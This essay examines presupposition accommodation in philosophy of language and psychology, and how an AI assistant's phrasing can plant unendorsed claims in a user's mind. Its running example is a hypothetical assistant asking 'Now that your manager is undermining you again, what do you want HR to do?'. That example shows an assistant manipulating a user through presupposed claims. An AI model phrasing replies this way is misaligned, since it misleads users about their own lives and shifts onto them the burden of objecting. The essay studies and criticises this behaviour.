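# Presupposition Accommodation as a Channel for AI Manipulation of Users

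## Presupposition, common ground and accommodation

A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. Someone who says "My sister works nights" states when the sister works and takes for granted that she exists. Listeners who had never heard of her usually go along without comment, which philosophers of language call accommodation. The logician Gottlob Frege discussed presupposition as early as 1892, and nearly all of the theory since concerns people talking to people. The theory is relevant to AI assistants because their replies also contain presuppositions. A user may go along with a claim about their own life that they never made and were never asked to judge.

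Suppose a user writes that their manager has given a project to a colleague, and asks for help with an email about it. The assistant replies, "Now that your manager is undermining you again, what do you want HR to do about it?" As a question, the reply asserts nothing, but it presupposes that the manager is undermining the user, that this has happened before, and that the user wants human resources to act. The user reported only that the project was reassigned, which happens for many ordinary reasons. Each of the three claims is therefore an unendorsed commitment, meaning a claim, evaluation or plan that is treated as accepted in a conversation although the user never stated or agreed to it.

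The same reply also presupposes that the user has a manager, which the user had said, and that the employer has an HR department, which most users would accept without noticing and without harm. Nobody can write a paragraph without presupposing something, and doing so is not in itself a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) opens by listing things its own first sentences presuppose, including that the entry had more than one author and would have at least two readers.

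### Triggers and tests

Linguists call the word or construction that carries a presupposition its trigger. The encyclopedia lists ten classes of trigger as a small sample. The table shows some common triggers in sentences an assistant might produce.

| Trigger | Sentence | Presupposed claim |
|---|---|---|
| "again" | "If she leaves you off the invitation again, write it down." | She has left the user off before. |
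| "stop", "continue" | "Have you thought about how to stop overspending?" | The user overspends. |
| "realise", "know", "regret" | "Does your brother realise how badly he treated you?" | He treated the user badly. |
| "now that", "since" | "Now that you've outgrown this job, where will you apply?" | The user has outgrown the job. |
| "the", "your" | "The real reason he cancelled may come out later." | He had a reason other than the one he gave. |
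| "it was ... who" | "Was it your landlord who lied about the deposit?" | Somebody lied about the deposit. |
| "when", "what", "why" in questions | "When will you tell your parents?" | The user is going to tell them. |

The standard test for a presupposition is to negate a sentence, turn it into a question or put it in an "if" clause, and check which of its implications remain. "Your manager is undermining you again" implies that your manager is undermining you now and has done so before. A reader still infers the earlier undermining from "Your manager isn't undermining you again," "Is your manager undermining you again?" and "If your manager is undermining you again, keep a record," so it is a presupposition. The reader can't infer the current undermining from any of these, because it is the main point of the original sentence, and a speaker who denies, asks about or supposes something doesn't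 assert it. "Now that" makes the current undermining a presupposition too. "You don't want HR involved now that your manager is undermining you" denies that you want HR involved but still presupposes that your manager is undermining you.

The question "What do you want HR to do?" implies that the user wants HR to act, but less strongly than it implies the other two claims. A user can answer "nothing" without sounding odd. That answer denies the wish but doesn't dispute the undermining or its history.

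A single test for presupposition can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, so the inference passes the negation test. But it disappears in "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly", so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises trying several embeddings. Stress can also change what a sentence seems to presuppose. A teacher who says "If the assistant disCOVers that your work is plagiarized, I will have to report it" seems to take the plagiarism as a fact, but stressing "plagiarized" instead leaves it open. A chat reply has no audible stress, so the reader has to guess which reading is meant.

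A hedge such as "maybe" tends to leave a sentence's presupposition unhedged. "Maybe Betty is trying to give up drinking" could mean only that Betty may be a drinker who is trying to stop. But readers prefer to take it as settled that she drank and to apply the "maybe" to the attempt, and the encyclopedia cites supporting evidence from studies of reading and response speed. If an assistant writes "Maybe your manager has gone back to undermining you", the user is likely to take it as settled that the manager undermined them before and to doubt only whether it is happening again.

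Another test is how a listener could object. Kissine and Pantazi (2017), in *Pragmatic accommodation*, illustrate it with a daughter who tells her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father can say "Hey! Wait a minute. I didn't know that you had a fiancé." It would be strange for him to object this way to the move, since the move is what she was telling him. In the running example, the matching reply is "Hey, wait a minute, I never said she was undermining me." Any user can say this, though doing so interrupts the conversation.

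### Assertion, implicature and framing

When a speaker asserts something, it becomes the at-issue content, the main point of the utterance, and the other party can answer it with a direct yes or no. Someone who answers "no" to "Your manager is undermining you" rejects exactly that claim. The conversation has still worked as it should because, as Kissine and Pantazi point out, a rejected assertion is a valid move. But if the question is "Is she undermining you again?", someone who answers "no" denies only that it is happening now and accepts that it happened before.

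An implicature is something a hearer infers from the speaker's choice of these words over others. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left some, but the speaker can add "in fact, he stole them all" without contradiction. The sentence also presupposes that there was a knave, and the speaker cannot take that back in the same way, because "The knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave" is contradictory. Similarly, an assistant that writes "Some managers would have asked you first" hints that this manager did not ask, and it can consistently add "and perhaps yours did." It cannot consistently write "She is undermining you again, and she has never done it before," because "again" presupposes that she has.

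Framing is the choice among descriptions of the same facts. "She approved three of your last four requests" and "She turned down one of your last four requests" give the same information but leave different impressions, and neither adds a claim that a reader could identify and deny. Framing and presupposition can be hard to tell apart in practice. "She took the project away from you" is one way to describe a handover, but it also presupposes that the project was the user's to begin with.

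### Common ground and the context set

The usual account of what people in a conversation take for granted comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) calls a claim common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. A speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common ground. The context set contains every possible situation compatible with the common ground, so it shrinks as the parties take more as settled.

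Stalnaker defines common ground by acceptance because belief would be too strong. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some reason, and to ignore for the time being the possibility that it is false. The usual reason is belief, but a court also presumes innocence, and a debater may grant a premise to see where it leads. In an example Stalnaker takes from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he lets it pass because the drink has no bearing on what they are discussing. From then on, they both treat as true something Bob knows is false. Bob is more likely to correct Alice if she asks "How old is he?" about his baby daughter.

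Stalnaker's later work narrows the gap between accepting and believing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), his 2014 book treats belief as the default for acceptance, which makes Bob's silent tolerance the special case. How often people end up believing what they have let pass is an empirical question.

Stalnaker's definition of common ground is hard to apply to a language model because it requires every party to have beliefs. The encyclopedia describes a rival view that may fit better, on which common ground consists of commitments that the parties make to one another. If Fred says that he saw a squirrel on the roof and Barney answers "Are you sure?", Barney acknowledges Fred's commitment to the claim but declines to share it. When a hearer gives no sign either way, people often assume that he shares the commitment. A user who simply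 answers the question about HR gives no such sign, and so may be taken to share its presupposition. It is no easier to say whether a model can have commitments in the full sense than whether it has beliefs. For a chat, though, it is enough to count as common ground whatever the parties treat as accepted, which the later turns of a transcript usually reveal.

### The update rule

The mathematics is short. Let C be the context set. Let *p* be the set of situations in which the presupposed claim is true, and *a* the set in which the asserted claim is true. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a simplification of the linguist Irene Heim's system from the early 1980s, a sentence can update C only if *p* holds in every situation in C. If it does, the new context set is C ∩ *a*, the situations in C where the assertion is true. If *p* fails somewhere in C, the sentence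 does not yet suit the context. Accommodation first replaces C with C ∩ *p*, and then the assertion can apply:

C → C ∩ *p* → C ∩ *p* ∩ *a*

The running example involves three yes-or-no claims: the manager is undermining the user now, she has done so before, and the user wants HR to act. None of them follows from the others, and the user's message leaves all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities open. "Now that your manager is undermining you" removes the four in which she is not. "Again" removes two of the remaining four, and "what do you want HR to do" removes one of the last two. Only one possibility is left before the user replies. The question then offers the user a choice among things HR might do, all of which fall within that possibility.

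Other replies rule out fewer of the eight possibilities. "I think your manager is undermining you" proposes ruling out four, and the user can reject the proposal by saying "no". "Has anything like this happened before?" divides the eight into two groups of four and asks which group contains the truth, without ruling any out. The user recovers little by answering the original question with "nothing". That answer replaces the one remaining possibility with another, in which the user does not want HR to act but the manager is still undermining them and still has a record of it.

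Under the same rule, accommodation should fail when C ∩ *p* is empty. This would happen if the user had written earlier that the manager had always been fair, because no situation in C would then contain past undermining. Von Fintel (2006) similarly concludes in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* that hearers are unlikely to adjust when everyone takes a presupposed claim to be false and knows that the others do too.

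When hearers can adjust the common ground, they often accept more than the standard theory requires. On that theory, "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" requires only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, yet hearers conclude that he has a wife. Von Fintel's explanation is that hearers try to work out which new common ground the speaker had in mind, and it would be odd for a speaker to know only the conditional. Similarly, when an assistant advises, "If you complain, mention the other times she shut you out," the user will gather that there were other times, even though the advice formally requires only that there were other times if the user complains.

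### Lewis's rule

The word "accommodation" comes from Lewis (1979), *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, which compares a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. The presuppositions in force are one component of the conversation's score. Lewis observes that it is surprisingly hard to say something that is unacceptable because a presupposition is missing. His rule is that if someone says something at time *t* that requires presupposition P, and P was not in force just before *t*, then P comes into existence at *t*, "ceteris paribus and within certain limits".

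Conversational score tends to shift so that whatever somebody has just said counts as correct play. Baseball score does not work this way, since a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. Lewis presents the shift as a tendency with exceptions and admits that he has not yet stated the rule very well, but he is clear that the other parties must tacitly acquiesce. If somebody answers a remark about the king of France with "But France has three kings!", the remark creates no presupposition.

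Lewis allowed that the parties may want different scores. They may all be trying to enlarge what they willingly presuppose together, or they may be at odds, like debaters who each try to get the other to grant parts of their case. The rule works in both settings, and it does not require that P be true or that the speaker have evidence for it.

### Repair, or an ordinary way to inform

Researchers have disputed ever since how a presupposition can come into existence on demand. One reading treats accommodation as a repair. The speaker has used a sentence whose requirements the conversation did not meet, and the hearer supplies what is missing so that the conversation can continue. Kissine and Pantazi describe accommodation this way, as the solution to a coordination problem, and compare the hearer to a dancer whose partner has made an unexpected move. Lewis's formulation suggests this reading,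 since in it presuppositions come into existence to make acceptable what would otherwise be unacceptable.

Stalnaker replies that the context does adjust, but that often there was no violation to repair. In his example, Alice tells Bob "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" when Bob had no idea that she had a sister. Both notice that she has spoken, much as two people in a room both notice when the lights go out. Bob learns from this that Alice takes it to be shared information that she has a sister. He also assumes that Alice knows whether she has one. So he comes to believe that she does, and at that moment the information is shared. Alice was right to expect this, and neither of them had to pretend anything.

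Von Fintel answers the objection that Alice cannot treat as common ground something that plainly was not. He argues that a presupposition has to hold by the time the hearer adds the sentence's main content to the common ground, which happens after the speaker starts speaking. He borrows an argument from an earlier paper by Stalnaker. To interpret the word "I", a hearer needs a context in which it is settled who is speaking, and nobody was speaking before the utterance. The relevant context must therefore be the one that the utterance has already changed.

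Von Fintel's own example is a colleague who arrives late to a meeting and explains, "I had to take my daughter to the doctor." The others may not have known that the colleague has a daughter, but they accept it and the meeting goes on. Von Fintel gives two circumstances in which hearers do this, and the example fits both. Hearers may have no view on the matter, believe that the speaker knows, and trust the speaker to be truthful. Or the claim may be irrelevant to their concerns, and they value a smooth conversation enough to allow some leeway.

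Some linguists think that accommodation solves a problem the common-ground theory itself created. Barbara Abbott, in a draft that von Fintel discusses, objects that the theory has to invoke accommodation so often that it may have misunderstood presupposition. On her view, a speaker offers presupposed and main content together and puts the uncontroversial part in the background. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue along related lines that verbs such as "know" and "stop" carry no built-in requirement on the context, and they derive the survival of the background claim under negation from what the verbs mean. If that is right, a listener who learns from "I've stopped smoking" that the speaker used to smoke does not need to accommodate anything. Von Fintel doubts that an account like Abbott's can predict which presuppositions survive in complex sentences, and the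 matter is unsettled.

Evidence from particular triggers does not fully support either camp. Kissine and Pantazi report a study by Judith Tonhauser and colleagues with speakers of Guaraní, an indigenous language of South America. The speakers accepted the equivalent of "I have to go now to feed my dog" from a job candidate whose interviewer did not know the candidate had a dog, but rejected "Our bus driver is eating empanadas too" when it was said to a stranger eating a hamburger. "Too" requires that somebody relevant has already come up, and a hearer cannot make that true just by accepting it. This contrast is hard to explain with a theory that treats all triggers alike, whether as ordinary information or as something to repair. "Again" is probably easier for a user to accommodate, because they can search their memory of a manager for an episode that fits.

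A presupposition can also be the main thing a speaker wants to communicate. The linguist Lauri Karttunen's example "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to commencement exercises" expresses regret, but its purpose is to keep the children out, and the parents may well object to that. In a 1974 passage that von Fintel quotes, Stalnaker lists reasons for presupposing something one wants to communicate, including that asserting it openly might be indiscreet, tedious or "rhetorically less effective". By 2002 he had added that it may be inappropriate to presuppose news on which the hearer would want to comment. He illustrates this with the daughter and her fiancé, an example he credits to von Fintel; her phrasing may amount to a request that her father treat the engagement as old news.

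The dispute over repair changes little about the outcome for the user of an assistant, since the context set shrinks by the same amount on either account. But it does show that the innocent cases depended on the speaker's authority. Bob's inference relied on the premise that Alice knows whether she has a sister, and the late colleague likewise knows whether they have children. In the exchange about the manager, the user knows more than the assistant. The assistant has only one message to go on, while the user has worked with this manager and is the only person who knows whether they want HR to act. Stalnaker's inference from "she takes it to be shared" to "so it must be true" therefore fails for the claim about HR and is doubtful for the other two. If the user still accepts the claims, they do so either to keep the conversation moving or because they trust the assistant's reading of events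 over their own.

An illicit update is an unendorsed commitment that enters by presupposition, is contestable, and matters to what the user will believe or decide. The existence of the HR department and that of the colleague's daughter are also presupposed, but each fails one of the other conditions. The HR department's existence is rarely contestable, since only a very small firm is likely to lack one, and no decision facing anyone at the meeting depends on whether the colleague has a daughter.

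## Why presupposed claims are hard to challenge

The user in the running example can reject the assistant's claims about the manager in one sentence, but first they have to notice that the question about HR contains those claims and put into words what the assistant never stated. They also have to set aside the question and the email they came for, and may feel they owe the assistant a reason.

People may not notice a false presupposition, even when they know the facts. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The mistake is in a part of the question that they aren't being asked about, as is the word "again" in the question about HR.

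### What a direct answer leaves in place

A user who notices a presupposed claim can still choose a reply that fails to challenge it. The table shows how various replies affect the first two presuppositions of "Now that your manager is undermining you again, what do you want HR to do about it?"

| The user's reply | She is undermining the user | She has done so before |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the project back for me." | Stands | Stands |
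| "Nothing." | Stands | Stands |
| "She isn't undermining me again." | Denied | Stands |
| "What makes you think she's undermining me?" | In question | Stands |
| "She isn't undermining me, and she never has." | Denied | Denied |

The third reply is a trap, because the user has repeated the assistant's "again" while trying to disagree.

Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, show the same thing happening between people. Three men see an acquaintance, Sarah, in a large SUV, and one remarks that she'll no doubt have her husband park it. He is hinting that women drive worse than men. A friend who answers "I don't think so" has denied only the prediction about parking, and could still add that Sarah drives very well for a woman. The hint is an implicature, not a presupposition, but a plain denial misses both because it applies only to what the speaker explicitly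 said.

The French linguist Oswald Ducrot thought that a presupposition limits how a conversation can continue. As Macagno (2023) explains his view in *Presuppositional Fallacies*, the hearer can accept the presupposed claim and carry on, or can end that exchange and perhaps start another about whether the claim is acceptable. Ducrot also described presupposition as a collective voice that includes both speaker and hearer. That makes objecting harder, because the hearer seems to be contradicting what everybody thinks, not just what the speaker thinks.

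One message can contain several such claims. Macagno analyses a tweet in which the Italian politician Matteo Salvini wrote that a plan to remove squatters in Rome was going ahead, despite "anti-community centers" that prefer drug dealers to policemen. Salvini explicitly claims only that the plan is proceeding without interruption, but the tweet implies five more claims. Readers probably already accepted two of them, that there were squatters and that there was a plan to remove them. The other three were contentious, including the claim that the centres are against society. A reader who replies that the plan has stalled doesn't challenge any of those three. Macagno calls this only an attempt to add to the audience's commitments, because its success depends on the setting and the parties' relationship.

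### Back-door speech acts

Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering and testifying. In *Blocking as Counter-Speech* (2018), the philosopher Rae Langton argues that a speaker can perform one speech act in the background of another, and she calls the background one a back-door speech act. Witek (2019), in *Illocution and accommodation in the functioning of presumptions*, discusses her example of a football supporter in Melbourne who shouts at a sluggish player, "Get on with it, Laurie, you great girl!" The supporter is openly telling Laurie to play better, but through back-door speech acts he also ranks women as inferior, testifies that there is something wrong with girls, and helps to make it permissible to treat them as inferior.

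To give an order openly, a speaker normally needs the hearer to recognise it as an order. A speech act performed through a presupposition doesn't need that recognition. The supporter succeeds if the crowd doesn't notice what he has implied, or notices and lets it go. The assistant's question about HR works similarly. It openly asks what the user wants, but what it presupposes amounts to testimony about the manager's past and a verdict on what she is doing now.

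Testimony and verdicts carry weight only if the speaker has some authority, and hearers can supply that authority too. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, borrows a case from the philosopher Richmond Thomason in which a group can't decide where to eat. One woman picks a restaurant and tells somebody to find cabs. Nobody objects, so she is now in charge. On Langton's account, two things happen at once. The group accommodates the presupposition that she may give orders, and because she now may, her instruction creates an obligation. Witek would call only the first of these accommodation, because it repairs the context in which she gave the order, while the obligation is an effect of the valid order.

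When someone presupposes that they have authority, other people's silence can make it true, because authority consists partly in others going along with it. A person can come to be in charge of a dinner this way. Most presupposed claims don't become true just because nobody objects. "Even George could win" presupposes that George is an unpromising candidate, and silence makes that claim acceptable in the conversation without making it true. Langton illustrates the limits of authority gained this way with a quack doctor selling snake oil. A crowd can make him credible by treating him as credible, but it cannot give him medical knowledge.

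An assistant's user is in a position rather like the crowd's. When the assistant writes "again", it presents itself as knowing the manager's history, and a user who answers without questioning the word treats the assistant as credible about that history.

Speakers can also borrow authority from elsewhere. Langton's example is a father who tells his sobbing son "Boys don't cry," an order whose force comes from a supposed social practice rather than from him. An assistant does something similar if it writes "HR will want to see the pattern documented." A user who wanted to deny that there is a pattern would then have to disagree with HR's expectations as well as with the assistant.

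In *Presupposition and Propaganda*, the philosopher Michael Randall Barnes doubts that any single utterance can do this much, because authority gained by going unchallenged is easily lost. A man who abuses a stranger on a bus may have such authority for a moment, but he loses it when he gets off or when somebody speaks up. Prominent propagandists keep theirs for years and across many audiences, and they build it through many utterances that supporters repeat, endorse and defend. Even the man on the bus draws on a hostility that other people have kept alive. Barnes concedes that Langton was mostly interested in sneakier cases and that he himself could be accused of changing the topic.

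His objection limits what the theory can explain about assistants. If users defer to an assistant about their own managers, a single use of "again" is unlikely to be the reason. Months of useful answers and the example of other people who rely on the assistant are more plausible causes. Langton's account describes how a particular claim goes unchallenged, while Barnes's better explains why a hearer would be disposed to accept it.

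### How blocking works

Langton calls a hearer's resistance to a presupposition "blocking". In full blocking, the hearer makes the implicit claim explicit and then rejects it, as in Caponetto and Cepollaro's reply to the remark about the SUV: "Are you assuming she can't park it because she's a woman? That's ridiculous." Making the claim explicit can be enough, and sometimes so is asking "What are you implying?", which leaves the speaker to spell the claim out.

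Blocking a presupposition succeeds if the claim no longer enters the common ground by default, even if the user accepts it later. Suppose the user writes, "Are you assuming she's undermining me? She moved one project," and the assistant points to a detail in the user's own message that the user had overlooked. If that detail persuades the user, the blocking has still worked, because the assistant had to argue for the claim openly.

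Witek distinguishes blocking a presupposition from defusing, which prevents the explicit speech act from counting at all. Asking "What do you mean, even George?" blocks the low opinion of George but doesn't challenge the assertion that he could win. Asking "Who do you think you are, deciding what to do for us?" blocks a would-be leader's claim to authority, so the order fails as an order. A user can similarly tell an assistant, "You don't know anything about my manager." This challenges the assistant's standing to say what the manager has done, and the user need not take a position on whether she has done it.

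### Who owes reasons

In *Ideology and the Persuasive Use of Presupposition* (1999), the philosopher Marina Sbisà describes presuppositions as "assumptions that ought to be shared". On Stalnaker's account, by contrast, a speaker presupposes what they believe the parties already accept. If an assumption ought to be shared, a hearer who doesn't share it appears to lack something they should have, and objecting means admitting that. Sbisà's examples come from newspapers and politics. As Barnes reports, she thinks that a columnist who presupposes hostility to the government is aiming mainly at readers who don't yet feel it, while offering reinforcement to those who do. She also expects real audiences to be mixed, so the same sentence may remind some readers of an opinion they already hold and introduce it to others.

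Theorists of argument describe the pressure on the hearer as a shift in the burden of proof, which normally falls on whoever makes a claim. According to Macagno's account of the logician Douglas Walton's view, a speaker who presupposes a claim presumes they have reason to think the hearer already accepts it. In some kinds of dialogue, the hearer must then refute or reject the claim, or become committed to it. These rules describe how a dialogue ought to go, and Macagno notes that real conversations seldom follow them.

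The speaker isn't always entitled to the shift. Witek discusses an exchange, originally Cristina Corredor's, about whether a colleague, C, should manage the accounts. One person says, "I presume his honesty." The other can accept this or decline and give a reason, such as the disciplinary proceedings still open against C from an earlier job. But the other can also say, "You know nothing about C!" If that is right, the presumption misfires and nobody has to give a reason for rejecting it. Witek suggests that people also make presumptions through presupposition triggers. Someone who presumes that Sue regrets buying a ferret implicitly presumes that she bought one.

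Witek considers a shift warranted only if the claim is easy to test by standards both parties accept, the speaker could gather more evidence if challenged, the conversation needs the claim as a premise, and both parties are critical and seek the truth. He developed these conditions from scientific testing and extends them only to some everyday arguments. The assistant's claim that the manager has undermined the user before meets the first three conditions poorly. People disagree about what counts as undermining, the assistant can gather evidence about this manager only by asking the user, and nobody needs the claim to write an email about a reassigned project. So the burden stays with the assistant.

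A user may still feel obliged to give reasons for challenging "again", and those reasons are hard to give. The assistant implied an earlier incident with that one word, and a single example would prove it right. To show that there was none, the user would have to go through their whole history with the manager.

### Bending and silence

Blocking a presupposition is riskier for some people than for others. It threatens the speaker's standing in the eyes of others because it accuses them of something they never said outright. Caponetto and Cepollaro warn that this can provoke retaliation, especially when someone contradicts a boss or a teacher. Members of the group under attack also run a greater risk of seeming oversensitive or humourless. Caponetto and Cepollaro cite psychological studies of how people react to those who confront prejudice.

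Repeating a claim to reject it may also reinforce it. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2022), in *Bending as Counterspeech*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The objection can make the claim the topic of conversation, and it can bring to mind associated ideas that may influence what people later decide. Research on misinformation supports the idea that people more readily believe associations that come to mind easily. In the running example, a user who writes "Are you saying she's undermining me?" has made undermining the topic, and may start going over old meetings with that word in mind.

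Caponetto and Cepollaro propose an alternative called bending, in which the hearer understands the objectionable point but responds as if the speaker had meant something more innocent. For example, Brown asks Zheng at a conference where she is from, meaning her ancestry, though she has an American accent like his own. She replies, "I'm from D.C. Aren't you, too?" and the talk turns to restaurants in Washington. The bending would fail if Brown said that he meant her ancestors. If he lets her answer stand, the official record of the conversation contains a question about her home town, regardless of what each of them remembers.

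Bending spares the hearer a confrontation, and nobody expects reasons from someone who hasn't openly disagreed. But it takes quick thinking, works poorly on blatant remarks, and closes off a discussion that might have changed the speaker's mind. The user could bend the assistant's question by replying, "If you mean the handover, I don't need HR. Just help me ask her how she wants it done." The assistant would probably accept this reading, but a chat model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier words, so "undermining you again" would remain in its input. A bent claim is therefore more likely to come back than one the user has expressly denied, though that is a guess.

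Silence can also express dissent when the speaker expects an answer. If one of the men by the SUV asks for comments on "the gal" who is about to smash the car, and his friends just look at him, he'll understand that they object. This hardly works in chat, where the assistant can't see the user's face. If a user ignores the question about HR and types "just write the email," the assistant can't tell whether the question annoyed the user or the user skipped it.

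### Objecting to an assistant

These accounts all concern people talking to people, and several of the difficulties they describe are smaller or absent in a chat with an assistant. An assistant can't retaliate as a boss can, and there is usually no audience. It has no face to lose in the ordinary sense, although some users are polite to machines out of habit. The text also stays on the screen, so a user can reread it and find the "again" that a listener would have missed. The user can ask what a claim is based on, for example with "What in my message suggests she's done this before?", or ask for a source if the claim is about the wider world.

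These advantages mainly help users who already suspect something, and chat may make suspicion rarer. People often consult an assistant because they expect it to know more than they do about, say, employment law or how to word a difficult email, and they may extend that trust to its reading of the manager. They are also focused on the email, so they have little reason to stop and question a presupposition that doesn't interfere with writing it.

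Presupposed claims are also harder to challenge in longer replies. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of catching each contestable presupposition, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one of *n* is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one presupposition and about 65% for ten. These figures are only an illustration, but even a fairly vigilant reader can miss a lot. Challenging all ten would also take longer than writing the email unaided.

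The evidence for these points is uneven. Text does persist and an assistant can't retaliate, but it is conjecture that users object more freely as a result. It is also conjecture that trust in an assistant's expertise spreads to subjects where it has none, for which Langton's quack is only a thought experiment. The question about Moses does show that people overlook false background claims, but it is a single short question about a story in which they have no stake. Users know their own managers much better than most people know Genesis, which should make mistakes easier to spot, though a long reply on a stressful subject might make them harder to spot.

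None of these theories predicts how often users correct assistants, so that has to be measured. Counting corrections in chat logs would give only part of the answer. A user who answers the question about HR without comment may agree that the manager is undermining them, may not have noticed the claim, or may have noticed it and thought it not worth a message. Others will close the window in irritation without objecting.

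## Whether people come to believe what they let pass

A user who answers the question about HR without objecting has let a claim about the manager's past into the common ground, but may still not believe it. Müller (2024), in *The epistemic pragmatics of presupposition effects*, distinguishes three kinds of accommodation: hearers knowingly go along with something, go along without noticing and change their beliefs, or go along without noticing but keep their beliefs as they were. Müller thinks only the unnoticed change of belief is a problem for epistemic vigilance, which means checking whether what one is told is true and whether its source is reliable.

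People can overlook a false claim without coming to believe it. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition: accepted information or embraced beliefs?*, describe a 1981 experiment in which the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson tested the question about Moses and the ark. Participants read the question aloud, so that nobody could skip the name, and many who missed the error still named Noah afterwards. To learn what people believe, an experimenter has to ask about the presupposed claim itself, preferably some time later, and not only count the errors that people miss.

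### Loftus's leading questions

*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) reports four experiments with 490 participants, who watched short films, answered questions straight away, and answered further questions later. In three of the experiments, some of the early questions presupposed something false.

One film showed a white sports car on a country road with no barn. Half of the 150 students were asked how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, and the other half were asked how fast it was going, with no mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, against 2.7% of the second.

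In another film, eight demonstrators disrupted a class. A week later, students who had answered a question about "the twelve demonstrators" remembered an average of 8.85, while those whose question mentioned "the four demonstrators" remembered 6.40. Only a tenth of each group gave the exact number from their question. The averages still differed without those students, at 8.50 and 6.67, so simply recalling the number from the question can't explain the result.

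Loftus's explanation is that witnesses partly construct what they remember. To estimate the car's speed as it passed the barn, a student pictures the scene with a barn in it, and a week later remembers that picture. But the students might also have reasoned that they remembered something about a barn and so must have seen one. In that case, any mention of a barn would have had the same effect.

The last experiment tested this. Another 150 participants watched a film taken from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group of 50 then answered direct questions about five things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that presupposed those things were in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group answered neither set of questions. A week later everyone answered the direct questions.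 The table gives the percentage who said "yes".

| Not in the film | Control group | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Centre line on the country road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage (it was a man) | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

Mentioning an object seems to have raised the share of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, although a difference of that size could be chance. Presupposing the object raised it by nearly 14 more. Even so, about seven in ten answers from the group asked the presupposing questions were correct.

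Giunta and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison. The direct question is about the bus, so students search their memory for a bus and may well notice that there wasn't one. The other question is about the children, so students might have missed the error because they were attending to something else. The group with direct questions also answered the same five questions twice, unlike the other group, so students who had already said "no" to the school bus could repeat that answer.

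Loftus's results also don't show whether presupposing a false claim is more effective than stating it. Loftus compared presupposing that there was a school bus with asking "Did you see a school bus?", but never tested a flat statement that one had passed, which might have misled just as many students. The comparison is still the relevant one for deciding how an assistant should ask about a user's history, since it resembles the choice between "What will you do now that she's done it again?" and "Has she done this before?"

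### The same falsehood, stated or presupposed

Two older experiments came closer to that comparison. As Giunta and colleagues describe them, the psychologist Peter Hornby read people sentences such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle" and then showed them a picture. People were less likely to notice a mismatch if the picture showed the girl on a scooter than if it showed a boy on the bicycle. Serge Bredart and Karin Modolo found that people caught the error in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" more often than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark." But linguists disagree about whether sentences of this form presuppose anything or only separate a topic from what is said about it.

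Giunta and colleagues tried to do better with 86 Italian postgraduate students and a cartoon lasting under two and a half minutes. A cat wrecks a bathroom while its owner showers. Among other things, it chews some toothbrushes and dislikes them. The students then heard 20 recorded sentences about the film and judged each one true or false, or said that they didn't know. The comparison rested on six false sentences, and each student heard each of these falsehoods in one of three forms. Capitals mark the stressed word:

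- "The CAT did not like the combs" presupposes combs and keeps them in the background.
- "The cat did not like the COMBS" presupposes them too but draws attention to them.
- "There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM" states that there were combs.

Three of the falsehoods were about things, like the combs, and three were about events in a clause beginning with "when", such as the cat scratching its nose. A week later the students judged plain statements of the same falsehoods, such as "There were combs."

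A correct answer scored 1, "don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows how much lower the students scored on the presupposed versions than on the stated ones. The two immediate figures for events are sums of coefficients from the statistical model.

| Presupposed falsehood | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Thing, in the background | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Thing, stressed | −0.31 | −0.02 |
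| Event, in the background | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Event, stressed | −0.26 | −0.22 |

A drop of 0.33 is equivalent to one student in six switching from the right answer to the wrong one, or one in three switching from the right answer to "don't know". So presupposition had an appreciable effect that day, and stress did not reduce it.

The immediate judgements are hard to interpret, though. A student who calls "The CAT did not like the combs" true may only be agreeing that the cat disliked whatever it was chewing. The test a week later is a better guide to belief, because the combs are the main point of the sentence there. On that test, the difference was statistically significant for events (p = .022 and .037) but not for things in the background (p = .093). Giunta and colleagues treat the difference for background things as a real effect in their discussion, and it may be one, but the evidence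 is weak.

They also suggest that accommodation consists of two processes: provisional acceptance, which keeps the conversation going, and belief updating. With a simple claim about a thing, stress might prevent belief updating without affecting provisional acceptance. With a more complicated claim about an event, the two would be harder to separate. They are right to call this speculative, because it depends on stressed and unstressed things having different effects after a week, and a direct comparison found no significant difference (p = .30). The contrast between things and events also depends on only three sentences of each kind, so it could come from those particular sentences.

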